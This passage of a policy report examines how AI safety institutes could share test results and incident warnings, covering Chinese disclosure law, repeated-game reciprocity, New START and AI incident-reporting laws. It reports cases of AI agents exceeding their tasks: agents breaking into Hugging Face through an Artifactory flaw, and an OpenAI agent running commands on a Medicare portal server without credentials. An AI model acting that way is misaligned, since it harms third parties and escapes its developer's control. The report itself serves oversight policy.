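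The Traffic Light Protocol avoids this by giving permission in advance. FIRST, an international association of computer-security teams, maintains it. Under the current version, the sender puts one of these labels on each message:

- **Red:** only the individual recipients may see it.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it within their organisation and with its clients, if they need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
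- **Green:** recipients may share it within their professional community but may not publish it.
- **Clear:** anyone may share it.

After the July break-in, OpenAI could have sent the details of the Artifactory flaw to the software's maker under a red label, and a warning about stolen credentials to the affected services under an amber one. It could have shared the lessons about how the agents behaved under a green label. The labels take almost no effort to use, but compliance is voluntary, and a recipient who ignores one risks little more than exclusion from the next message.

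An institute can also explain how it runs a test but withhold the scores, so that a partner learns nothing about how advanced the models are. This suits tests of reliability or bias. For tests of cyberattack capability, it is usually safer to share the scores and withhold the tasks, because the tasks are more dangerous, but the partner then has to take the scores on trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with sealed computing environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. If these work at scale, an institute could test a foreign model without showing its owner the questions.

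Finally, a third party can screen information before passing it on. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to the space agency NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. Pilots trust the arrangement largely because NASA cannot punish them. METR and Redwood did something similar when they read OpenAI's transcripts and published an analysis of them, but OpenAI chose both organisations and set their brief. A go-between for American and Chinese institutes would need enough expertise to recognise a dangerous detail and enough independence for both governments to trust it. Holding secrets from both countries would also make it an attractive target for spies.

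### China's rule on software flaws

Each of these limits is a promise that a law may force the recipient to break. On 12 July 2021, three Chinese agencies issued regulations on security flaws in network products, effective that September. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, vendors must pass every report of a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, lists the regulations among China's current cybersecurity rules (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

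Others probably read the reports after the ministry does. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, exploits flaws that companies and researchers submit. Temple-Raston (2024) reported a similar finding by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that state-sponsored hackers receive the information. Both bodies are American, and the commission's job is to look for threats from China, but their conclusions fit the rule's design, which gives the state the details before most users have a patch.

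If CAISI found a flaw in a Chinese company's AI software and warned the company under a red label, the company would have to tell the ministry within two days, despite any promise to CAISI. Originator control would fail in the same way. A method for testing reliability would be safer to send, because it contains no flaw to report. CAISI could also wait until the company had fixed the flaw before telling other Chinese partners, though this would leave them exposed in the meantime. It is less clear whether a jailbreak, which exploits a model's training rather than a mistake in its code, counts as a flaw in a network product.

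The regulations also restrict what China can give back. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says that nobody may give information about an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer. A Chinese researcher who had discovered the Artifactory flaw could have told Artifactory's maker but could not legally have warned Hugging Face, which suffered the attack, or UK AISI. A Chinese institute could not legally keep a promise to exchange such warnings with foreign institutes.

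American agencies also keep some flaws secret for espionage. They decide case by case through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says the process generally favours disclosure, but Recorded Future sells security services, and outsiders cannot check most of the decisions. A Chinese institute that warned CAISI of a flaw could not rule out that the NSA, which works with CAISI on cyber tests, would use it before it was fixed.

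### Courts, public records and export rules

Close allies face the problem too. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary had objected that publication would break originator control and might lead the United States to share less. The judges ordered it partly because an American court had already made similar findings public. Parliament later restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures, so the case probably worries Britain's partners less today.

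In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a foreigner, request records from a federal agency such as NIST. Exemptions cover classified material and confidential commercial information, which would often include a company's test data. They cover an unclassified report from a foreign government institute less clearly. A Traffic Light label would not help, because under FIRST's standard the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. Officials could classify the report, since American secrecy rules treat information that a foreign government supplied in confidence as sensitive, but then most of the engineers who could fix the problem would lack the clearance to read it. The act also does not authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress.

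Export rules can also stop an institute from sending what it promised. The U.S. Commerce Department's export regulations cover technical data as well as goods. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export to that person's country, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers who work with rivals may have to consult the department's Commerce Control List, which includes encryption software.

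These rules restrict sharing a warning less than sharing a test. The controls on technology for making intrusion software exempt the exchange of information needed to fix a flaw or respond to a cyber incident, if it goes to the people responsible for the repair. A report to the maker of a faulty product should therefore qualify easily. A set of working attacks for testing AI models might not, because its purpose is to measure the models, not to repair the targeted software.

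The regulations generally do not apply to information that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. CAISI could therefore post a test method on its website without a licence but might need one to send the same method privately to Beijing. Marking the method amber or red would rule out this exemption, because a document with limits on its distribution doesn't count as published. To avoid needing a licence, an institute has to give up control over who reads the method and any chance of asking those readers for something in return.

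## Enforcing an exchange by making disclosure conditional

An institute that sends its reports privately can stop sending them. A partner that wants the next report badly enough will send something back without a court order. Game theorists study this kind of pressure with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each round and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

### A repeated exchange, step by step

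Suppose a large institute, A, and a small one, B, exchange reports every quarter. In each round A can send x reports and B can send y, and both send on the same day. Each report from B is worth v_A to A. Each report A sends reduces A's gain by c_A, which accounts for the work of preparing the report and the risk that someone misuses it. B's corresponding figures are v_B and c_B. When both deliver, A gains v_A·y − c_A·x in that round and B gains v_B·x − c_B·y.

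If the two institutions interacted only once, neither would send anything, because sending makes the sender worse off whatever the other side does. With further rounds, each has something to lose. Let d be the weight each puts on the next round compared with the present one. A d of 0.9 can mean that a report next quarter is worth 90% of the same report today. It can also mean a 10% chance that the exchange ends after each round for some unrelated reason, in which case it lasts ten rounds on average.

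Now suppose that any omission ends the exchange for good. If A keeps sending, its gains over all rounds add up to (v_A·y − c_A·x) / (1 − d). If A stops, it receives B's reports once more without paying for them, which is worth v_A·y, and then gets nothing. Continuing is at least as good as stopping when

d·v_A·y ≥ c_A·x.

A keeps sending reports only if what it expects to receive next time, weighted by d, is worth at least as much as what it loses by sending its own reports now. B keeps sending when d·v_B·x ≥ c_B·y.

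If v_A = 1, c_A = 1.5, v_B = 6, c_B = 1 and d = 0.9, A's condition requires at least 1.67 reports from B for each of its own, and B's condition allows at most 5.4. These figures are invented, but they are plausible for a pair in which A already knows most of what B could tell it and has more secrets to lose, while B learns a great deal from each report.

| B's reports for each report from A | A's gain per round | B's gain per round | Does the exchange last? |
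|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −0.5 | 5 | No, A leaves |
| **2** | 0.5 | 4 | Yes |
| **3** | 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| **5** | 3.5 | 1 | Yes |
| **6** | 4.5 | 0 | No, B leaves |

An exchange lasts only if both sides would be worse off without it. Under one-for-one exchange, A loses half a unit every round and would leave even if B never missed a delivery. Exchanging equal value fails too. If B sent six reports for each one from A, each side would receive six units' worth of information, but the burden of sending six reports would cancel B's gain. Strict equality can therefore destroy an exchange between unequal institutions, because equalising the number of reports or their value ignores what each side loses by sending them.

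Only the ratio between the contributions matters, so a partner's small size also limits how much it can make a larger one share. In the earlier example, A ran 50 evaluations a year and B ran 5. By sending all five, B could make A share at most three. A would keep the other 47, although B would gain 6 from each and A would lose only 1.5 by sharing it.

In *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*, Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025) analyse a related game for groups of any size. A steady pattern of contributions can last only if each player gives no more than d times a weighted sum of what the others give. They also find that players can sometimes use their resources more efficiently by varying their contributions from round to round.

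The range of workable ratios shrinks as d falls. If A and B exchanged reports once a year instead of every quarter, the same impatience would give a d of about 0.66, and the range would narrow to between 2.3 and 3.9. No ratio works when d is below 0.5. Frequent small deliveries are therefore safer than one large annual package. CAISI's turnover of directors also lowers d, because a partner who doubts that the next director will honour an arrangement has less reason to honour it now.

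A known final round is worse still, because nobody can punish an omission in it. Neither side then has a reason to deliver in that round, or, as a result, in the round before. Experimenters avoid this by hiding which round is last. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, ran some of their games for a random number of rounds between 20 and 25.

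In those games, pairs of volunteers decided how much of a recurring income to pay into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each payment by the player's "productivity" and split the result evenly. When one player had three times the other's income and was also more productive, the pair paid in about 70% of its income, roughly as much as pairs of equals. When the richer player was less productive, the pair paid in about 55%. Theory predicts some of this drop, since no threat from the poorer player can make the richer one give everything.

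A large institute with the most useful reports resembles the richer, more productive player, which is encouraging. But the volunteers knew each other's exact incomes and productivities, while an institute doesn't know how many reports its partner holds or how useful they would be.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

The harshest available threat is to end the exchange after any omission, but accidental omissions would trigger it too. If each institute misses 5% of its deliveries because of illness, legal delays or a broken server, the exchange will end after about ten rounds on average, even though both sides want it to continue.

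Tit-for-tat is a milder rule, under which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous around 1980, when it won a tournament of repeated games that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for programs submitted by researchers. An institute following this rule withholds one delivery for each one it fails to receive, then resumes.

Mistakes still do lasting damage if both sides follow the rule. Suppose A misses a delivery by accident. In the next round, B withholds, while A sends as usual because B delivered last time. In the round after that, A withholds because B did, and B sends. They keep taking turns punishing each other until another accident breaks the pattern.

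Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study the evolution of cooperation mathematically, published a remedy in *Nature* in 1992. Their simulated players made mistakes and copied successful strategies. Tit-for-tat replaced the uncooperative strategies, but then generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates even after an omission, replaced it. With the payoffs Axelrod had used, the most successful players forgave about one omission in three.

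Too much forgiveness makes omissions profitable. Suppose B forgives a share g of A's omissions. By skipping a delivery, A saves c_A·x and loses B's next delivery only with probability 1 − g. A therefore keeps sending only if

d·(1 − g)·v_A·y ≥ c_A·x.

At two reports for one, B can forgive at most about 17% of A's omissions, while A can forgive up to about 63% of B's. B must be stricter because A gains little from the exchange and is easily tempted to skip a round, whereas B has much to lose. If both forgive as much as they can, an accidental omission by A leads to fewer than two further missed deliveries on average. At three for one, A gains more, so B can forgive more of A's omissions, and the limit becomes 44% for both sides.

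An undetected omission has the same effect as a forgiven one. If B forgives nothing, it must therefore detect about 83% of A's omissions, while A needs to detect only about 37% of B's. If B detects 90%, it can forgive only 7% of the omissions it detects. B, the small institute, needs better detection than A but probably has fewer means of achieving it. Omissions are easy to spot when an agreement fixes the number of reports, but much harder when a partner only has to report incidents.

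Accidental lapses can harm cooperation even when institutes forgive them. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), simulated populations of players who took turns were much less likely to settle into cooperation when mistakes were more frequent. Institutes that respond to each other's reports also take turns, so reminding them before each deadline may help more than forgiving them for missing it.

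### When the giver benefits from giving

If A gets a spillover benefit e from each report it sends, its net loss per report is only c_A − e. In the example, one-for-one exchange becomes workable once e reaches 0.6. Once e exceeds 1.5, A is better off sending its reports even if B never replies.

The game that Hübner and colleagues analyse has the same feature, because every player gets back part of what it contributes. In their two-player example, one player recovers 75% of its contribution and the other recovers 55%. With a d of 0.9, an exchange can last even if the first gives almost twice as much as the second. Hübner and colleagues assume that no player recovers everything it contributes, because a player that did would not be tempted to hold back.

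A large spillover removes that temptation but also weakens the threat. If e is 2, A gains half a unit from every report it sends. If B stopped replying, A would only hurt itself further by stopping too, and B can work this out. A might still withhold reports for a quarter or two to try to get B's back, since B's are worth 2 a round at two-for-one. This would work only if B believed that A would persist, and in the meantime anyone the withheld reports could have protected would be exposed.

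Safety information varies greatly in how much the sender benefits from the recipient having it, compared with what the sender gives up by sharing it. Sharing the basic design of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union benefited the United States far more than it disadvantaged it, so the United States could share the design without getting anything in return. A warning that one's own AI agent has escaped and is attacking a foreign network is probably similar, because the sender does not want the other government to mistake the attack for a deliberate one. At the other extreme, a government that shares a set of working cyberattacks for testing models gives up a lot for a doubtful benefit.

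Most safety methods lie between these cases, and the same method can change category when accident losses change. In the earlier illustration of Sheehan's 25-to-2 rule, the United States gained by sharing without a return when its accident losses were 10 units a year. If those losses had been 5 units, it would have needed a return worth at least 0.75 units.

Spillover also depends on the recipient. A country with powerful models and careless testing can do the giver a lot of harm, so the giver benefits from making that country's systems safer. Helping an institute in a country with no advanced models brings the giver almost no such benefit, although that institute may need the help more. Self-interest alone could therefore lead a large institute to help a dangerous rival before a harmless small partner, except that disclosure to rivals usually has the greatest downsides for the giver.

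### Whether rivals care who gains more

All of this assumes that each side cares only about its own gain. The political scientist Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that states also worry about a partner gaining more than they do, because the partner may later use the advantage against them. In his formula, a state values an exchange at its own gain minus k times the amount by which the partner's gain exceeds it. The factor k measures how much the state fears that partner, so it is larger between rivals than between allies.

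At two-for-one, A gains 0.5 a round and B gains 4. If k is 0.5, A values the exchange at 0.5 − 0.5 × 3.5, or −1.25, so it leaves even though it gains from the exchange. If both sides reason this way, the workable range shrinks from 1.67–5.4 to about 2.9–4.4. The more unequal the gains, the sooner the exchange fails, and help from a strong institute to a weak one usually produces unequal gains.

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied in 1991 that the objection is strongest when there are only two states. When there are more, two states that refuse to cooperate may both fall behind the states that do. Britain and Japan have little reason to care which of them learns more from an exchange of test results. The United States and China are much closer to the two-state case, since each government regards the other as its main competitor in AI.

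Fear of relative gains can make a threat to withhold credible again despite spillover. With e at 2, A would gain 0.5 by giving B a report without getting one in return, but B would gain 6. If A had a k of 0.5, it would value that gift at −2.25 and refuse to make it. When two rivals do share something without getting anything in return, it is most likely to be a warning or safeguard that prevents harm to the giver without improving the recipient's models much.

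### New START

The clearest modern case of withholding information to restore an exchange comes from nuclear arms control. New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also required each side to give the other a database twice a year that included the number of warheads at every missile and submarine base. Between these updates, each side had to notify the other when a missile or launcher moved or changed status. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides were also to exchange flight-test data "on a parity basis", for an equal number of launches by each side, up to five a year.

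The New START exchange worked for most of its life. By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). That is nearly six notifications a day over twelve years.

The breakdown began with a pause in inspections that both sides agreed to in March 2020 because of Covid. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from visiting American sites. In November it called off a meeting of the joint commission that handled disputes. The State Department declared Russia in breach in January 2023. On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and a week later it stopped sending data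 and notifications. It promised to respect the limits on weapons and to keep announcing missile launches.

The United States responded in steps. American officials offered to continue the twice-yearly exchange (Fortune, 2023) and withheld their own update only after Russia refused. They kept sending daily notifications for another two months, although Russia was sending none. In May they published the American totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, but withheld the warheads' locations.

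On 1 June the United States also stopped the notifications, withheld its flight-test data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) described these measures as proportionate and reversible, as the law of countermeasures requires, and said the United States would reverse them if Russia complied. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the measures would deny Russia the benefits of a treaty it refused to follow and uphold "the principle of reciprocity".

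Russia did not resume the exchange. American and Russian officials had met the week before the June measures, but Moscow "refused to change their current course", according to a State Department official quoted in Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found that Russia sent no data, allowed no inspections and attended no commission meetings in 2024. In December of that year, Russia repeated its promise to respect the treaty's limits but declined to discuss American doubts about whether it was keeping to them.

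Those doubts concerned a small number of weapons. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The State Department had high confidence that Russia made no large-scale increase above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly for part of the year. The Deep Cuts Commission explains that satellites can count launchers fairly well, but that the warheads on them are harder to count without notifications and inspections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that three annual reports in a row could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit.

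The United States had probably threatened to withhold the wrong thing. According to an analysis by the Russian International Affairs Council, the final straw for Moscow was having to report where its bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with American intelligence. This Russian account may be biased in Moscow's favor, but it describes an increase in the burden of disclosure that American data could hardly offset. In the numerical example, B would leave a two-for-one exchange if the burden of each report rose from 1 to 3, because its two reports would then impose a burden of 6 a round in return for something worth 5.4. That calculation already includes A's threat to stop.

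Withholding kept Russia from receiving detailed American data without giving anything in return. It is hard to tell how much Russia minded, and no one can know whether it would have behaved worse if Washington had kept sending everything.

After the suspension, both governments said they would keep announcing long-range missile launches, which the United States did under a separate 1988 agreement. Each side benefits when the other knows that a launch is a test, so neither has much reason to stop. Both also said they were still observing the treaty's main limits, which each could abandon if the other did.

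The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer included no verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty that would include China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records that on 11 February Russian officials again promised to observe the limits as long as the United States did. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

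The comparison with AI has limits. The two nuclear powers had similar arsenals and exchanged the same kinds of data, so neither had to decide what a fair return was. They could also monitor each other by satellite if the exchange stopped. An AI institute whose partner stops reporting incidents may have no other way to learn about them.

### Other responses to an omission

An institute can reduce its deliveries gradually instead of stopping them. A partner that sends half of what it promised would get half in return, and both could recover quickly from a misunderstanding. At two-for-one, A can deter B by withholding 37% of its next delivery, because B values A's reports so highly, while B would have to withhold at least 83% of its own to deter A. Gradual reduction therefore works mainly for the stronger partner, and a small institute may have to withhold almost everything to deter a large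 one.

The weaker side may do better by adding something besides reports to the exchange. One-for-one exchange failed in the example because A received too little, but it would work if B also gave A something worth at least 0.67 a round, such as the services of an employee who could test models in B's language. Otherwise, B might have to write extra reports, which it lacks the staff to do.

Linkage can also be a threat, like the 30% tax that the United States used to obtain foreign bank data. But linkage exposes the exchange to disputes about other matters. Russia demanded an end to American support for Ukraine before it would return to New START. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that governments can still keep arms control fully separate from such disputes. Tying AI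 safety reports to chip exports would carry the same risk.

Reputation lets other institutes help enforce an exchange. If B learns that A has cheated another institute, B can refuse to deal with A, and A then loses several exchanges for one omission. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes experiments and computer models in which people cooperated more when they could choose their partners, because cooperative players chose each other over the rest. But people also choose partners for their wealth and productivity, so large institutes might still prefer to deal with each other rather than with a small institute that has a perfect record.

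The institutes can also agree in advance on what happens if one of them misses a report. New START allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspending only part of the treaty, so the two governments disputed whether Russia's suspension was legal. A memorandum between AI institutes could require a partner that misses a report to explain why within 30 days. If it gave no acceptable reason, the other could withhold its own routine reports until the missing one arrived.

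Urgent warnings should be exempt from any clause that makes disclosure conditional, because sending them late would not undo the harm caused by the delay, and most of the people harmed would not be the officials who missed the deadline. The memorandum should also come up for renewal well before it expires, so that neither side ever knows it is in the last round of exchange.

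## Detecting what a partner has not reported

An institute can respond to an omission only if it knows about it. But a partner that promised to report serious incidents may have nothing to report for a year, and from outside its silence looks the same as concealment.

### What a year of silence means

Suppose an institute starts the year thinking there is a 20% chance that its partner conceals incidents. A concealing partner sends nothing, whatever happens. An honest one reports everything, so it stays silent only if it has no incidents. If incidents occur independently at an average of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ). Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance of concealment after a silent year as

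0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−λ)).

| Incidents an honest partner would expect in a year | Chance that it has none | Chance of concealment after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 61% | 29% |
| **1** | 37% | 40% |
| **2** | 14% | 65% |
| **4** | 2% | 93% |

If a partner is expected to have four incidents a year, a year without reports is nearly enough for an accusation. If it is expected to have one every two years, a year without reports is barely a reason to ask questions, and the institute would need eight such years to become equally suspicious. The institute therefore needs to know the base rate, which nobody has established for serious AI incidents. A first official count may come from California, whose emergency office must send the legislature a yearly report starting on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions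 Code*. But California's legal threshold is so high that the count could easily be zero.

A partner may also fail to report incidents because it has not noticed them. An honest partner that has four incidents a year but notices only one in eight will report 0.5 a year on average, so the first row of the table applies to it, not the last. Poor monitoring is therefore a good excuse for silence, which gives a partner some reason not to monitor closely.

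The formula also assumes that a concealing partner hides everything. A partner could instead report a few harmless incidents and hide the serious ones, and the formula would not detect this. Incidents may also come in clusters, because one flaw can let agents into five companies in a week. If they do, years without reports are more common than the table implies and are weaker evidence of concealment.

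### From the company to a foreign government

An incident at an American company reaches a foreign government through official channels only if the company notices it, the company decides that it must report it, the agency that receives the report passes it on, and someone abroad recognises what has arrived. If each of these four steps works 80% of the time, only 41% of incidents get through. In the example with four incidents a year, the chance of concealment after a year without reports would then be 56% instead of 93%.

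A report can easily stop at the third step. California's law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets state officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. A foreign institute couldn't request the reports as public records either, because the law exempts them, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive them with trade secrets blacked out. New York's law is looser, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). It allows transmission to "other governmental entities" but doesn't specify whether these include foreign institutes.

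Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think the United States should use this provision, because the European AI Office may soon receive reports that matter to American security.

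### The laws that make companies report

| | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone's life or health is in imminent danger |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, from 1 January 2027 | The same developers | The same incidents | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours in imminent danger |
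| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| **China's cybersecurity incident measures** | Anyone who operates a network in China | Harm to networks or data, in four grades of severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 2 hours for central government bodies; 4 hours for others |

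A separate article of the EU Act sets deadlines of up to 15 days for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as medical devices, but most obligations for these systems do not apply yet.

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two, tampering with or stealing a model's parameters and losing control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophe, which, according to Counsel Stack, means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

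Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may not have had to report even the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was small, and it was debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to solve their task. It was even harder to show that the risk of catastrophe had increased. The law therefore requires a developer to establish the facts that a report is supposed to help the government find out. When a developer does report, it must give little more than the date and a short statement.

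New York adopted California's definition but shortened the reporting deadline. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company counts as a large developer once its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the first fine would be at most 0.2% of its revenue. A company that feared a scandal might well prefer the fine to reporting an incident.

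China's measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set much lower thresholds. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), an incident is "relatively major", the second-lowest grade, if it exposes the personal data of over a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan, about $700,000. California's threshold for property damage is about 1,400 times higher. An operator that can't yet explain an incident by the deadline must report the basic facts then and the rest later. It must also submit a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident. Penalties are heavier for operators whose delay or concealment causes serious harm, and lighter for those that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

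Lawyers disagree about which incidents the Chinese reporting deadlines cover. Mayer Brown interprets them as covering only incidents that are at least relatively major, whereas Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* describes them as covering incidents of every grade. In answers to reporters, the Cyberspace Administration of China gave the deadlines without mentioning a minimum grade, which fits the second reading better.

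The more important difference is that the American laws require the model's developer to report, while the Chinese measures require the operator of the damaged network to report. If an AI agent from a Shanghai laboratory broke into an American hospital's network, the laboratory might not have to report it to Beijing under these measures, because no network in China would have been damaged.

It is therefore hard to dispute Paul Triolo's point that both countries need domestic reporting duties before they can agree on a bilateral threshold. He told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. California's law would not cover most such events because they injure nobody. Chinese law would cover many that had victims in China, but possibly few that began there. If the two governments adopted this trigger now, each would be promising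 information it cannot reliably collect.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

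| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI has no record of the breach** | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 |
| **OpenAI knows but has not told Australia** | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| **The notice travels to the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute** | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face affair. It attributed the next delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, looked at the email for almost 36 hours. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and, according to Tom's Hardware's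 *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, reported the breach to the national cyber security centre that day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

Shorter legal deadlines would not have reduced the first 55 days, because each period starts only when somebody discovers the incident. Counting from 12 August, a four-hour rule would have brought the notice the same day, New York's 72 hours by 15 August and California's 15 days by 27 August. The American laws probably wouldn't have applied, because nobody was hurt and the blocks that the agent is known to have evaded belonged to the Australian government, not to OpenAI.

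To warn Australia promptly, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents while they were running. It would also have had to send a preliminary notice before it finished investigating, as the Chinese measures require, and send it to a contact that was staffed at the time, such as Services Australia's 24-hour security centre, rather than to the mailbox it used. The agency would then have needed a rule for passing the warning on. In China, the authority that receives a report of a major incident must inform the national regulator within an hour, whereas Australia's AI Safety Institute waited nine days to be informed.

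A longer delay before publication is easier to defend than a delay in telling the victim. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models and left this one out. Its reporting framework has a "Slow Track" for cases that affect a third party, which gives the victim time to repair the flaw before attackers read about it. The victim's need for time to make repairs is also a reason to tell it sooner.

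Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, yet Albanese took the matter up with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A threshold based on damage would have excluded a case that Australia wanted to know about. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, expects the United States and China to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would also exclude this case. Triolo's trigger depends on what the agent did, not how much harm it caused, so it would include the case.

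### Chernobyl and the 1986 Convention

Governments have been slow to report much worse accidents. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, found radioactive particles on a worker's shoes. They first suspected their own reactor, but the Swedes ruled that out and traced the wind back to the Soviet Union. Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

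Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force a month later. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, it has 136 parties, including four international organisations.

The duty to notify begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The rule covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and satellite power supplies. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but states may report other accidents voluntarily (IAEA, *Convention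 on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

A state must immediately report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, to the countries that may be affected. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken, and keep this information up to date. Each party must also name a contact point that is always available. If Australia and OpenAI had had such a contact point, the notice wouldn't have sat in a mailbox for a day and a half.

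The Convention is weak on enforcement. The state where the accident happened judges for itself whether the release could matter abroad, with no numerical limit to apply. The treaty gives the IAEA no power to inspect a suspected site and sets no penalty for failing to report. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of that clause when it joins.

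The Convention's record is hard to judge because large accidents are rare. Japan informed the IAEA about the trouble at Fukushima on the day of the 2011 earthquake, but it could hardly have hidden that accident. A better test came in autumn 2017, when laboratories across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air. France's radiation safety institute placed the source between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that an accident had occurred, and no other country reported one. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so whoever was responsible could have argued that the Convention didn't apply.

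Other countries learned of the Chernobyl release in 1986 and the ruthenium-106 release in 2017 from their own instruments. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident makes early, detailed information more likely from willing states, but detection doesn't depend on it. AI incidents leave no radioactive fallout, so an AI treaty modelled on the Convention would need some substitute for the detectors that alerted Sweden in 1986.

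### Ways to check a partner's reports

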